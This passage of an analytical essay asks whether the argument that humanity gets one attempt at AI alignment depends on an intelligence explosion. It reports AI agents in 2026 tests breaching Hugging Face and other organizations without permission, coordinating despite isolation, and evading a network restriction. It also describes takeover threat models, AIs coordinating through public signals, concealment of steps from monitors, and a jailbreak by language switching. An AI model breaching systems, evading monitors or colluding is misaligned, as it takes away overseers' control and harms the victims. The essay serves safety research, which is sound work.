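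A commenter on the post, Vadim Kosoy, added that the world's infrastructure is becoming more automated, which makes it easier for an AI to survive without people and gives it more systems to attack. The threshold can therefore fall over time, and a model that was safe to release because it depended on human workers might become unsafe some years later without any improvement.

This scenario is weakest on defence. If AI improves slowly and many groups have it, defenders also get better AI, and an attacker keeps its edge only if attack is much easier than defence in that area. Sotala suggests it may be, but also quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier's observation that society has mostly won so far because attackers couldn't do enough damage. The historical argument for a lasting lead is even weaker. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued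 from past cases that one project could gain such an advantage even in a slow takeoff, but later added a note saying the argument had "made a big mistake".

In the 2008 argument, recursive self-improvement explains why an AI would gain a decisive advantage. Without it, such an advantage is still possible but harder to explain. It would have to come from a jump in capability, a weakness in people's defences, or AIs that are strong only in combination.

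### Several AIs and four kinds of advantage

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the combined case in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). He connects "first critical try" to the first time AIs have a decisive strategic advantage. From then on, the AIs could take over if they tried, so people's survival depends on what the AIs choose to do. He distinguishes four kinds of advantage, only one of which requires AIs to cooperate with each other.

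| Kind of advantage | People lose control if | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries to take over alone | Keep the rest of the world strong relative to every single AI |
| Coordination | Several AIs that can work together all try to take over | Depend less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and deny them ways to coordinate |
| Short-term correlation | Many AIs seek power within a short period without coordinating | Blocking coordination is not enough, so this is the hardest to avoid |
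| Long-term correlation | Many AIs seek power over a long period without coordinating | Notice and correct each case before too many others follow |

Yudkowsky's premise that the rise would happen inside one project leads to a unilateral advantage. In that situation, the first critical try is a single AI's choice, and people may not know that the AI has that choice yet. Carlsmith thinks people can plausibly avoid this situation and should try to. He counts copies of an AI as one agent if they share a history and work toward the same outcome in the world. By that standard, an AI could have a unilateral advantage while working for ten thousand different companies, so selling it widely does not by itself spread power among many agents.

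If no AI is strong enough to take over alone, the most likely reason is that other AIs restrain it. A bank that fears a superhuman hacker may need a superhuman AI to protect its network, and a company may need one AI to supervise another whose work no employee understands. The AIs that protect and supervise might then be able to take over together with the ones they restrain. If locality is removed in this way, a takeover depends on the choices of a group of AIs instead of the choice of one.

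The group has to meet stricter conditions than the single AI. Enough of its members must have the wrong goals, and they must be able to agree on a plan without people noticing. Carlsmith points out that AIs might restrain one another without having a private channel for such an agreement. People could also do some of the guarding themselves, or use goal-free software that they can check. He still expects some group of AIs to gain this kind of advantage eventually if development continues, and he doubts that people could keep highly superhuman AIs from coordinating.

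AIs can also fail at the same time without agreeing on anything. A war or a natural disaster might give many of them a better chance of seizing power. Or one AI might try, and others might join in because they expect it to win or want a share. One reader of the essay suggested that almost any public event could serve as a signal. If every badly aimed AI reasons that it should act when a certain event happens, they will all act together without exchanging a message.

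Second attempts can remain possible if events unfold over a longer period. In Carlsmith's example, an AI escapes from its developer and copies itself onto servers in one country, and another AI later does the same elsewhere. People may have regained full control before the second escape if it comes six months after the first, but probably not if it comes only a few days later.

The interval matters because each repair takes time, which the earlier calculation called H. If an AI escapes every six months and people take three months to deal with it, no AI is loose half the time. If one escapes every week and repairs still take three months, about 13 are loose at any moment. Whether people lose control then depends on how many loose AIs the world can withstand. Speed matters here too, as the rate of failures relative to repairs, and failures can come quickly even if no AI is improving.

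Of the four kinds, only a unilateral advantage produces the 2008 scenario, in which one project switches on one machine. For the others, the first critical try is made by a population of AIs, perhaps built by rival companies. A careful company could get its own AI right and the world could still fail. This makes the problem harder to solve in one place, but also makes a single mistake less likely to be fatal, unless the AIs share the flaw.

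### Lessons from weaker systems

The last premise was that weaker systems don't teach their makers enough. Carlsmith explains why having only one attempt is not alarming in itself. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water gets no second chance if it is poisoned, but the sip is reasonable because poison is very unlikely. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, usually by practising in similar conditions with less at stake until they know enough to be confident.

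If developers could learn as much about strong AIs from weak ones as engineers learned about the Moon landing from earlier tests, the AI's goals would still be final, but they would probably be the right goals. The premise that developers would learn less than this therefore supports the claim that a mistake is likely, not the claim that it would be permanent.

Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes what such lessons have to achieve. He calls a situation a dangerous input if it gives an AI a real option of going rogue and succeeding. Developers can't test directly whether the AI would refuse that option, because they could lose control if it didn't. They have to train and test it in safe situations and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones. He thinks this needn't be hopeless, since he is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the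 chance, although the friend has never had one.

Developers have some advantages over anyone judging a friend. They can put an AI through an enormous number of safe situations, change one detail at a time, and watch how each change in training affects its behaviour. Psychologists can't do anything like this with people. The AI also has to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will meet, not in every conceivable one.

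Carlsmith counters that more capable AIs are safe in fewer situations. An AI extremely good at manipulation may be dangerous in any long conversation, and one extremely good at hacking may be dangerous on almost any computer. An AI's makers may also be unable to judge whether its work is honest, or the AI may behave well during tests to pass them. The classifier in the tank story, by contrast, learned the wrong thing without trying to mislead the Army.

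Christiano is optimistic for a different reason. He thinks developers can keep training an AI as its intelligence rises, so they don't have to train it at a low level and hope that its behaviour survives a leap to a high one. That removes much of the gap in intelligence, but the AI's opportunities will still differ, because its training can't include real chances to take over, however gradually it becomes capable of doing so.

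In a discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one participant granted that conditions in which mistakes kill differ from those in which they don't, but said the two "might be similar in the relevant respects". A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. One exception is a hair dryer designed for America's 120 volts, which may burn out on Australia's 230, but engineers know that voltage matters and can allow for it. Nobody yet has a comparable list of the differences that matter for an AI's goals. Neither the newness of the dangerous case nor success in the safe cases shows whether the lessons will carry over.

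### Irreversible and unprepared

The 2008 argument concludes both that a failure past some point can't be undone and that people will reach that point unprepared. Christiano accepts that we need to get alignment right on the first critical try, but disputes that we can't learn anything from experiments and failures before it. He complains that Yudkowsky often equivocates between these two claims. The table shows the removal test for both conclusions.

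| Premise removed | Is a failure past the threshold still permanent? | Are people still likely to arrive unprepared? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement with high returns | Yes, if AI gains the power another way | Less likely, unless ability jumps for another reason |
| A fast rise | Yes | Less likely, unless AIs hide their goals |
| One project | Yes, if several AIs act together or fail alike | Somewhat less likely, because outsiders can find faults |
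| A gap in power | No, people can overrule the AI | They may be, but they can try again |
| Resistance to correction | No, the AI lets people change it | They may be, but they can try again |
| Poor lessons from weaker systems | Yes | No, if people apply the lessons |

Only two of the premises are needed to show that wrong goals would be permanent. If an AI, or a group of AIs, can defeat attempts to correct it, and wrong goals would lead it to do so, then any wrong goals it has at that point are final. How fast it became powerful doesn't matter. An AI that people spent fifty years building by hand would be just as hard to correct as one that built itself in an afternoon, if the two were equally powerful and equally determined to resist correction.

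The conclusion needs both premises, that the AI resists correction and that it is extremely powerful. An AI that resists correction but is no stronger than its makers will probably lose, as in Salib's case of AIs that refuse to build their successors. If an extremely powerful AI accepts changes to its goals, its makers can correct it many times, provided each correction comes before it does irreparable harm, such as killing everyone.

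Permanence alone is also not enough to make a failure worrying. Carlsmith gives the example of a scientist who runs a small experiment near a supervolcano. The scientist couldn't learn from setting it off, but nobody worries if the chance of that is tiny. The argument is alarming only if people are also fairly likely to give an AI the wrong goals. Most of the 2008 material on self-improvement is relevant to that likelihood, because a fast rise in capability leaves little time for repairs and a sudden jump leaves few intermediate systems to study.

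The chance of a fatal mistake depends on how many repairs are made before the threshold, but the failure would be equally permanent however many there were. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI's goals are wrong, and each repair before the threshold removes a fifth of the remaining chance. After the 24 repairs of the slow case, the chance of a fatal mistake is about 0.2%. After eight repairs it is about 8%, and with no repairs it is still 50%.

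Now suppose that ten of those 50 percentage points come from faults that AIs can hide until they are strong. Repairs can't reduce this part. The chance is then 50% with no repairs, about 17% after eight, and about 10% after 24. Slowing the rise still helps a great deal, but going from eight repairs to 24 cuts the risk by less than half, because most of the risk left after eight comes from hidden faults.

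*A shift in arguments for AI risk* gives sudden jumps a larger role, describing them as crucial to three claims in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: that a single AI could gain a decisive advantage, that people can't solve alignment by trial and error, and that an AI is likely to behave well until it is strong enough to turn on its makers. Jumps do seem crucial to the claim about trial and error. They seem less so to the claim about an AI turning on its makers, since hidden goals could lead to that without a jump. Calling them crucial to a decisive advantage is too strong if Sotala is right that an edge in one kind of attack might be enough. Jumps make such an advantage much easier to explain, but a slow rise doesn't rule it out.

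Yudkowsky's later definition of the first critical try also suggests that ruling out a second attempt doesn't require recursive self-improvement. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky gives five examples of AIs dangerous enough to rule out another attempt, and only two of them improve themselves or build something smarter. The other three can already design nanotechnology or manipulate people at will.

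If self-improvement is mainly a reason to expect people to be unprepared, evidence of slow progress should reduce that worry without weakening the claim about permanence. Christiano holds roughly this combination of views. He expects AIs to get better at improving themselves gradually, without crossing a crucial threshold at which they become able to do it, yet he thinks there is a good chance of an abrupt "coup" in which AIs permanently disempower people. He also thinks AI could go from doing a tiny minority of the world's intellectual work to a large majority within a few years. That is slow compared with the weeks or hours in the 2008 argument, but it may still be fast for a government.

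### When no single moment marks the loss of control

The removal test has so far assumed a point after which people can no longer correct an AI. There may be no such point. Carlsmith notes that an attempt to take over succeeds with some probability, so there may instead be a series of AIs, each more likely than the last to succeed if it tried.

A blurred threshold could restore second attempts. An AI that acts with a 5% chance of success will probably fail, and its failure would give people very strong evidence that something was wrong. Such attempts are still dangerous, since three of them carry a 14% chance that at least one succeeds. But an AI that can wait until its chance is 90% provides no such warning. How much a blurred threshold helps people therefore depends on how early badly aimed AIs would act.

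An AI that expects its makers to replace it with a successor that has different goals has a reason to act early. If developers replace their models every few months, many AIs with the wrong goals may have a poor chance of achieving them now and none later. Some might try and fail while they are still weak. This would be a dangerous way to collect evidence, but it would make a long period of undetected failure less likely.

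People might also lose control without any AI trying to take it. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* attributes a version of this view to Christiano and Katja Grace, another AI researcher. They argue that if companies deploy advanced AIs throughout the economy before anyone solves alignment, human values will eventually fade from prominence, even if progress is gradual. A commenter on *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* similarly proposed that a first critical try is any new process that people are unlikely to stop once it goes badly, because they either can't or won't.

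Dependence can make a failure permanent even without a gap in power or an AI that resists correction. If hospitals, banks and power companies all run on AIs whose goals are slightly wrong, people might be able to switch them off but decide that losing those services would do too much harm. The claim that permanence needs both premises therefore holds for a takeover but not for every way of losing control.

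Another commenter asked whether any person or group has the kind of control people fear losing, even now. For instance, nobody can stop all research of a given kind around the world. If no one has that control, part of the problem is that people could never correct a mistake made by an entire economy. No one has the authority to withdraw a technology that thousands of companies depend on, even though a single company can withdraw a faulty product.

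Even when control is lost gradually, there can be a last chance to reverse the loss. Suppose that withdrawing AI from a country's economy would cost 1% of a year's output today, and that this cost doubles every two years. If the government would pay at most 10%, its last chance to withdraw AI comes after about six years and eight months, even though nothing unusual happens on that date and no AI becomes stronger than the government. If a visible failure persuaded the government to pay up to 20%, it would have two more years.

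## The first-attempt claim restated without an intelligence explosion

If an AI's wrong goals can become permanent without a sudden takeoff, Yudkowsky could drop the takeoff from his argument and keep the conclusion. He did this in stages between 2021 and 2025, mostly in reply to people who expected AI to improve gradually. In the later versions he still argues that developers get one attempt, but he bases this on the difference between an AI that could take over the world and one that could not.

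### Christiano's gradual takeoff

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took up the case for a gradual takeoff in a post, "Takeoff Speeds". Hanson had expected the first AIs to be copies of human minds, which looked less likely as machine learning advanced. Christiano argued instead from how technology usually improves, citing the fairly smooth progress of chess programs, ships and computers.

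Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) quote much of the post in a later exchange. By the post's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows about 3% a year, so it doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19% a year.

Christiano reasoned that people who can build an incredibly powerful AI could have built a very powerful one somewhat earlier, which would already have changed the world. He applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes him as saying that an AI that is great at improving itself will come after one that is "mediocre at self-improvement". He expected the feedback loop to speed up growth without producing a jump.

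On this view, people would see the change coming and could test AIs slightly below human level, so they would not need to get every technical detail right in advance. Christiano's test implies about four years of clearly abnormal growth, enough time for 16 repairs that take three months each. But growth figures show only that AI is powerful, and a repair can't start until somebody notices that an AI's goals are wrong. Christiano also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

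Christiano also answered the argument from the gap between chimpanzees and humans. In his view, evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could make them much better at both. AI companies do select for usefulness, and would have found such an easy improvement earlier. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. Sales leap overnight when the company finally sets one up, but few companies would make that mistake.

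Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance, because it raises the possibility that AI might develop differently without giving the curve it would follow. He thought the human case shows that a small change to some possible design brings a very wide range of abilities. He accepted that recent AI systems had gained broad but shallow abilities in a way that had not happened in evolution. This concession helps Christiano, because people can study such systems, but it doesn't rule out a later change of the kind Yudkowsky described.

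### Smooth progress with abrupt effects

Yudkowsky went through Christiano's post line by line in September 2021. He granted that every powerful AI would have a precursor, but denied that the precursor would have a comparable effect. He argued that Fermi's pile produced hardly any power an hour before it became critical, even though it was almost critical by then, and that the Wright brothers' prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

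His example of concealment matters most for second attempts. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing does nothing suspicious, because it expects people to catch it, but it acts once it is sure it can hide everything. Its behaviour therefore changes suddenly, even though its skill at concealment has grown smoothly.

A rough calculation (not Yudkowsky's) shows how little extra skill this may take. Suppose a takeover needs 50 steps, and people would stop it if they noticed any one of them. An AI with an independent 95% chance of hiding each step would get through all 50 about 8% of the time. With a 99% chance per step, it would succeed about 60% of the time, and with 99.9%, about 95%.

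Developers could still measure the skill itself, for instance by asking an AI to hide a harmless task from a monitor. Christiano's point that training weeds out AIs that hold back suggests that developers would often get an accurate result. But Yudkowsky still expected them to misinterpret the evidence. He thought that when an AI first learned to avoid whatever its operators objected to, they would mostly be pleased. If they were alarmed instead, he expected them to fail to align it and somebody else to go ahead. His forecast concerns human skill and competition, so it doesn't depend on the speed of takeoff.

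Yudkowsky also doubted that people would see a warning in the economy. Regulators and companies adopt technology slowly, so an AI that designed vaccines in an hour instead of a day would hardly affect how soon people received them. He forecast that growth would stay near 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. Christiano expected people to be alarmed well before then. Yudkowsky replied that Covid had arrived in fairly predictable waves, yet governments had not sped up approvals or built many more vaccine factories.

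In the exchange, recursive self-improvement is one of several reasons a small technical advance might have a large effect. Yudkowsky sketched an AI that rebuilds itself inside a laboratory, hides its ability and sets up a copy elsewhere, but he warned readers not to treat this story as the basis of his whole view. He also gave reasons that don't require recursive self-improvement, including a single missing insight and a threshold in the outside world, such as full concealment.

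### The first critical try

Yudkowsky restated the claim in 2022 in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He writes that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they operate an AI at a dangerous level of intelligence, because failure at that level kills everybody. He thinks people would eventually learn which of their ideas worked if they could go back four years each time an AI destroyed the world.

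Fast gains in ability are a separate item in the list. The concern there is that they could break many safety measures at once. That would make failure on the critical try more likely, but it isn't what makes the try critical. Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn a great deal from weaker systems but argues, as Carlsmith later did, that some problems may appear only when an AI has a real chance to take over.

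The 2008 argument relied on locality, with one project pulling so far ahead that nobody could check it. In 2022, by contrast, Yudkowsky supposed that five other groups would gain the power to destroy the world within two years of the leader. A careful leader then can't solve the problem by waiting, because each of the other groups may make its own critical try. The close competition that Hanson expected is therefore a reason for haste in this version of the argument.

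In his reply the same year, Christiano accepted that there would be a critical try, but he thought researchers could prepare for it by building small models of alignment failures and studying them with ordinary experiments. In his view, the lack of a second try makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific problem much less.

### The book of 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the argument to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, released on 16 September 2025. *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the book's three parts as the basic case that AI is dangerous, a fictional story of a disaster, and proposals for preventing one. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test", and compare alignment with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, where engineers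 also face failures they may be unable to undo.

In the story, a company called Galvanic leaves a new model, Sable, to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable reasons mostly in long lists of numbers instead of English, and the company uses other AIs to translate some of these lists imperfectly. Sable's concepts drift away from the ones the monitors recognize. The book compares the monitors to an alarm for thoughts about gods throwing lightning bolts, which might work in both English and Spanish but would miss someone thinking about electricity. Sable finds a way around its training against escape and eventually takes over.

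The AI redesigns itself into a vast superintelligence only after people have lost control. Yudkowsky and Soares also allow for thousands of powerful AIs that wait for a suitable day to act, and they write in their online supplement that it is hard to say whether a single AI would dominate. The book's argument therefore requires neither recursive self-improvement nor one project far ahead of the rest. It still requires that an AI can overcome people and wants to, and that people have not learned enough from the weaker systems that came before it.

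Some reviewers doubted that Yudkowsky and Soares had changed their thinking very much. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* describes them as trying to move from a sudden-takeoff framework to a broader one, closer to that of mainstream researchers, while still sounding as if they think within the old one.

### Collier and Harms on whether the explosion is needed

Clara Collier reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk* in *More Was Possible* (2025). In the original text, she called an intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows" and complained that the book gave it two sentences. She argued that people will have more than one attempt if AI progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. Yudkowsky answered that his case doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. Collier noted his denial in a revised version of the review but disagreed with it.

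Max Harms wrote the fullest reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). Harms, who works at MIRI, agrees that the institute has long talked about explosive self-improvement but says the book taught him how little the core argument relies on it. He compares a dangerous AI to an asteroid that astronomers have detected too late for more than one attempt to deflect it. People already know a lot about spacecraft, all of it useful, but they still get only one attempt because the consequences of missing would be global, lethal and irreversible.

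Harms thinks slow progress would help, and he wants policies that slow AI down. He compares working on weaker AIs to a video game in which the player gains skill by fighting minor enemies before meeting the boss. He says this practice is valuable, but that failing with a weaker system means failing at a related and probably easier goal. If an AI tries to take over and fails, its makers learn from the attempt, but they still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

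He also objects that continuous progress can be fast. *AI 2027*, a forecast that extrapolates existing trends, ends in an intelligence explosion. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* had already distinguished discontinuous progress from progress that is fast but continuous, which resolves part of the disagreement.

Collier replied in the comments that her wording about the explosion had been inaccurate. She kept a narrower claim, that the book's argument needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and earlier systems. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nothing anybody now plans to do can work, and she argued that to know this, they would have to know that lessons from existing systems won't carry over. She would have accepted a book arguing that the chance of disaster is unacceptably high.

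She also denied that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. An AI's ability to do so depends on the world as well as the AI, so no fixed level of intelligence marks the threshold. Biologists had told her that the engineering in takeover stories would take many slow experiments. There might be a wide range of capability in which AIs surpass human experts but can't defeat everybody, and people's decisions while AIs are in that range could determine the outcome.

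Harms accepted much of this. He agreed that the book does not prove superintelligence is certain to kill everyone, and said it is hard to know how good alignment research will be when the first superintelligence arrives. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about how easily a misaligned superintelligence could take over.

### Whether Sable is a jump

Collier and another reader also argued over the book's fictional story. She described Sable as waking up with new abilities and desires. He objected that engineers, not Sable, had introduced its reasoning in numbers, and that the book mentions AIs thinking, as early as 2024, about how to avoid retraining. He thought the three technical advances combined in Sable were no more remarkable than the differences between successive generations of real models.

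Collier replied that if Sable only does more intensely what earlier models did, studying their failures should help to contain it, and that if such study doesn't help, Sable must differ from them radically. A third participant suggested a way out of this dilemma, in which an AI's concepts change just enough to mislead its monitors, even without a large gain in ability. He imagined a humourless supervisor who can control an earnest model but misunderstands it once it learns sarcasm.

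In this scenario, the jump would occur in the reliability of a safeguard rather than in the AI's ability. Developers who plotted only ability would see a smooth line while their monitoring stopped working. They could test the monitor by planting known bad behaviour and checking whether it is caught, but such tests cover only the kinds of behaviour they think to plant.

Past failures didn't settle the matter either. One defender of the book argued that the problem was probably hard because developers' safeguards had failed repeatedly. He cited a passage about chatbots trained in English to refuse certain requests. In 2024, users could still get around those refusals by asking in Portuguese. Collier replied that developers had fixed the worst failures once they tried, and that many others came from laziness or commercial incentives. Both readings give reason to doubt that second attempts would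 help, since a company that could fix a fault but doesn't bother makes no use of its second attempt.

Another commenter agreed with Yudkowsky that people would eventually lose any contest with much smarter AIs, but thought a gradual approach would probably work if its supporters took the comparisons with reactors, probes and computer security seriously. He complained that they mostly used gradual progress as a reason not to take those comparisons seriously.

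### The objection that there is no single system

A commenter on Harms's essay disputed the idea of "one shot". The commenter argued that, without an explosion, AIs will gain control gradually, through many releases that each do a little more, and no company will ever release a single AI that takes over. Because no one release would decide everything, developers can release an imperfect system, observe what goes wrong and correct the next one, as Microsoft did after its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved badly in 2023.

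He compared this with genetic engineering. If people kept improving it, engineered humans would one day surpass everybody else in health, strength and intelligence. They could in theory seize power together, but he thought they would more likely take over senior jobs and a growing share of wealth slowly. Nobody could point to the moment when engineers built "the superhuman".

The comparison supports gradual change better than it supports second attempts. Once engineered people held most of the power, everybody else might be unable to take it back, even if the shift had been slow. But everybody else might not mind if the engineered people had grown up in ordinary families and shared their values. The equivalent for AI would be developers correcting the goals of each wave before the next one gained more control.

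One reply described two ways to resist the claim that people get only one attempt. One is to deny that a critical try will ever happen, because people will be able to contain every failure and try again. The other is to accept that one will happen but expect people to be ready, with help from earlier AIs and better institutions. The long comment takes the first position, and Christiano's 2022 reply is closer to the second. The first is the stronger claim, because a single failure that people couldn't contain would refute it.

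Another reply argued that a point of no return can pass long before any AI visibly takes over. Its first example was that investors had come to rely on AI for much of the stock market's value, which people already used as an argument against stopping development. Its second was that OpenAI had split over disagreements about alignment, and the wider world hadn't repaired the damage. This is the gradual loss of control through dependence described earlier, without the single moment that Harms's asteroid analogy depends on.

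A third reader pointed out that having several competing AIs helps only if the ones with good goals keep up with the rest. If safety work slows an AI down, companies that skip it will have the stronger systems.

### Facts and definitions

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "shot". Harms counts only attempts to align an AI that could take over. If such an AI would certainly use its power when misaligned, nobody can fail and try again, however fast or slow progress is. The claim is then nearly true by definition, and it is compatible with people being very likely to succeed. Collier counts any system whose failure teaches people something useful about the dangerous one, so by her definition gradual progress brings many shots, even if the last is fatal.

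The word "superintelligence" raises the same problem. Harms says that the "It" in the book's title means a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world, so an AI that tried and failed would not count as "It". Collier wants evidence that the AIs companies are likely to build will have that power, and a definition can't provide that evidence.

Four questions remain after everyone has agreed on what the terms mean. The last column, which is not part of the original exchange, lists evidence that would help answer each one.

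| Disputed fact | The single-attempt view | The gradualist view | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do lessons from weaker AIs carry over? | Some do, but probably not the crucial ones | Enough of them may | Safety methods that keep working, unchanged, on much stronger models |
| How wide is the range between expert ability and the power to take over? | Possibly narrow | Probably wide | Measured limits on experiments, manufacturing and persuasion |
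| Does control pass through a decisive attempt? | Yes, by one AI or by many | No, it passes gradually | Whether people can still withdraw AIs from important work |
| Will people act on warnings? | Too weakly or too late | Often enough to matter | What companies change after a failure, and whether it recurs |

Recursive self-improvement could change every one of these answers by narrowing the range, producing a decisive AI and leaving people little time to act. But the single-attempt answers in the table can also be right without it.

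### Byrnes's case for a sudden, local jump

Some researchers still expect something close to the 2008 scenario. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), describes a small team whose system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months, on very little hardware. He says that most safety researchers now consider this extremely unlikely or already refuted, but that he is much closer to believing it than they are.

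Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a kind of AI that researchers have yet to discover, rather than from today's language models. It would be far more powerful than they are, and built on a fairly simple set of learning principles like those of the human cortex. A language model starts by imitating human writing, so it is useful long before it is brilliant. An AI that had to work everything out for itself might look useless until its design was almost complete, and then need little further research to surpass people.

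He argues that this jump could happen even without recursive self-improvement, because human researchers could supply the last few ideas. His view supports the last premise of the 2008 argument better than anything in the book does. If the dangerous AI comes from a new method, people may learn little about it from years of watching language models fail. The new AI might also never be widely used commercially, and the long comment's argument depends on such use to reveal faults.

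Byrnes's case depends on a discovery that nobody has made. One critic gave about a 3% chance to an extreme version in which a small team, with the equivalent of fewer than 32 Nvidia H100 chips, goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. The critic expected a new method to work first on very large computers and to take some time to pass through the human range of ability. Large companies already run the biggest experiments they can afford, so they might well find such a method before it is cheap enough for a small team to use.

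The comments on Harms's essay contain a milder version of the claim. One reader imagined companies building a data centre with a million chips, language models then ceasing to improve, and somebody finding a better algorithm a few years later. The idle hardware would produce the jump. Another reader replied that new methods take time to scale up, and that AIs smart enough to improve themselves might refuse to, for the reason Salib gives.

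### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at two companies got into real computer systems without permission. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes how agents taking a test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

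Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency (July 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

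Gradualists can cite all of this. The systems failed visibly, an outside victim raised the alarm, independent investigators examined the agents' behaviour, and both companies stopped some of their work to make changes. Nobody had to get the agents right the first time. The failures also came before any AI could take control, which is when Christiano and Collier expect people to learn from them.

Supporters of the single-attempt claim can cite the same events. The companies could make repairs only because the agents were unable to take control, so the companies kept their computers and could switch the agents off. Hundreds of supposedly isolated agents also worked together, which weakens the hope that many copies of an AI will restrain one another. And agents trying to understand a scoring system had little reason to hide from people for months, but an AI seeking power might have a reason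 to do so.

The dates show roughly how long a repair takes. OpenAI needed seven to nine days to connect the attack with its own agents, and restarted its largest run 48 days after the attack began. If AI ability doubles every four months, it grows by about 30% in 48 days, which is slow enough to leave ample time for such a repair. If ability doubled every week and training continued, it would grow more than a hundredfold in that time. Anthropic's earliest breach went undisclosed for at least three months, long enough for ability to grow by about 70% even if it doubled only every four months.

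A restart also doesn't prove that a repair has worked. On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI resumed its largest run, an agent in a training run got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India (September 2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other tool-use training of its most capable models. The July repair may have worked if the two failures had unrelated causes, but if they had the same cause, OpenAI had used one of its second attempts without removing the fault.
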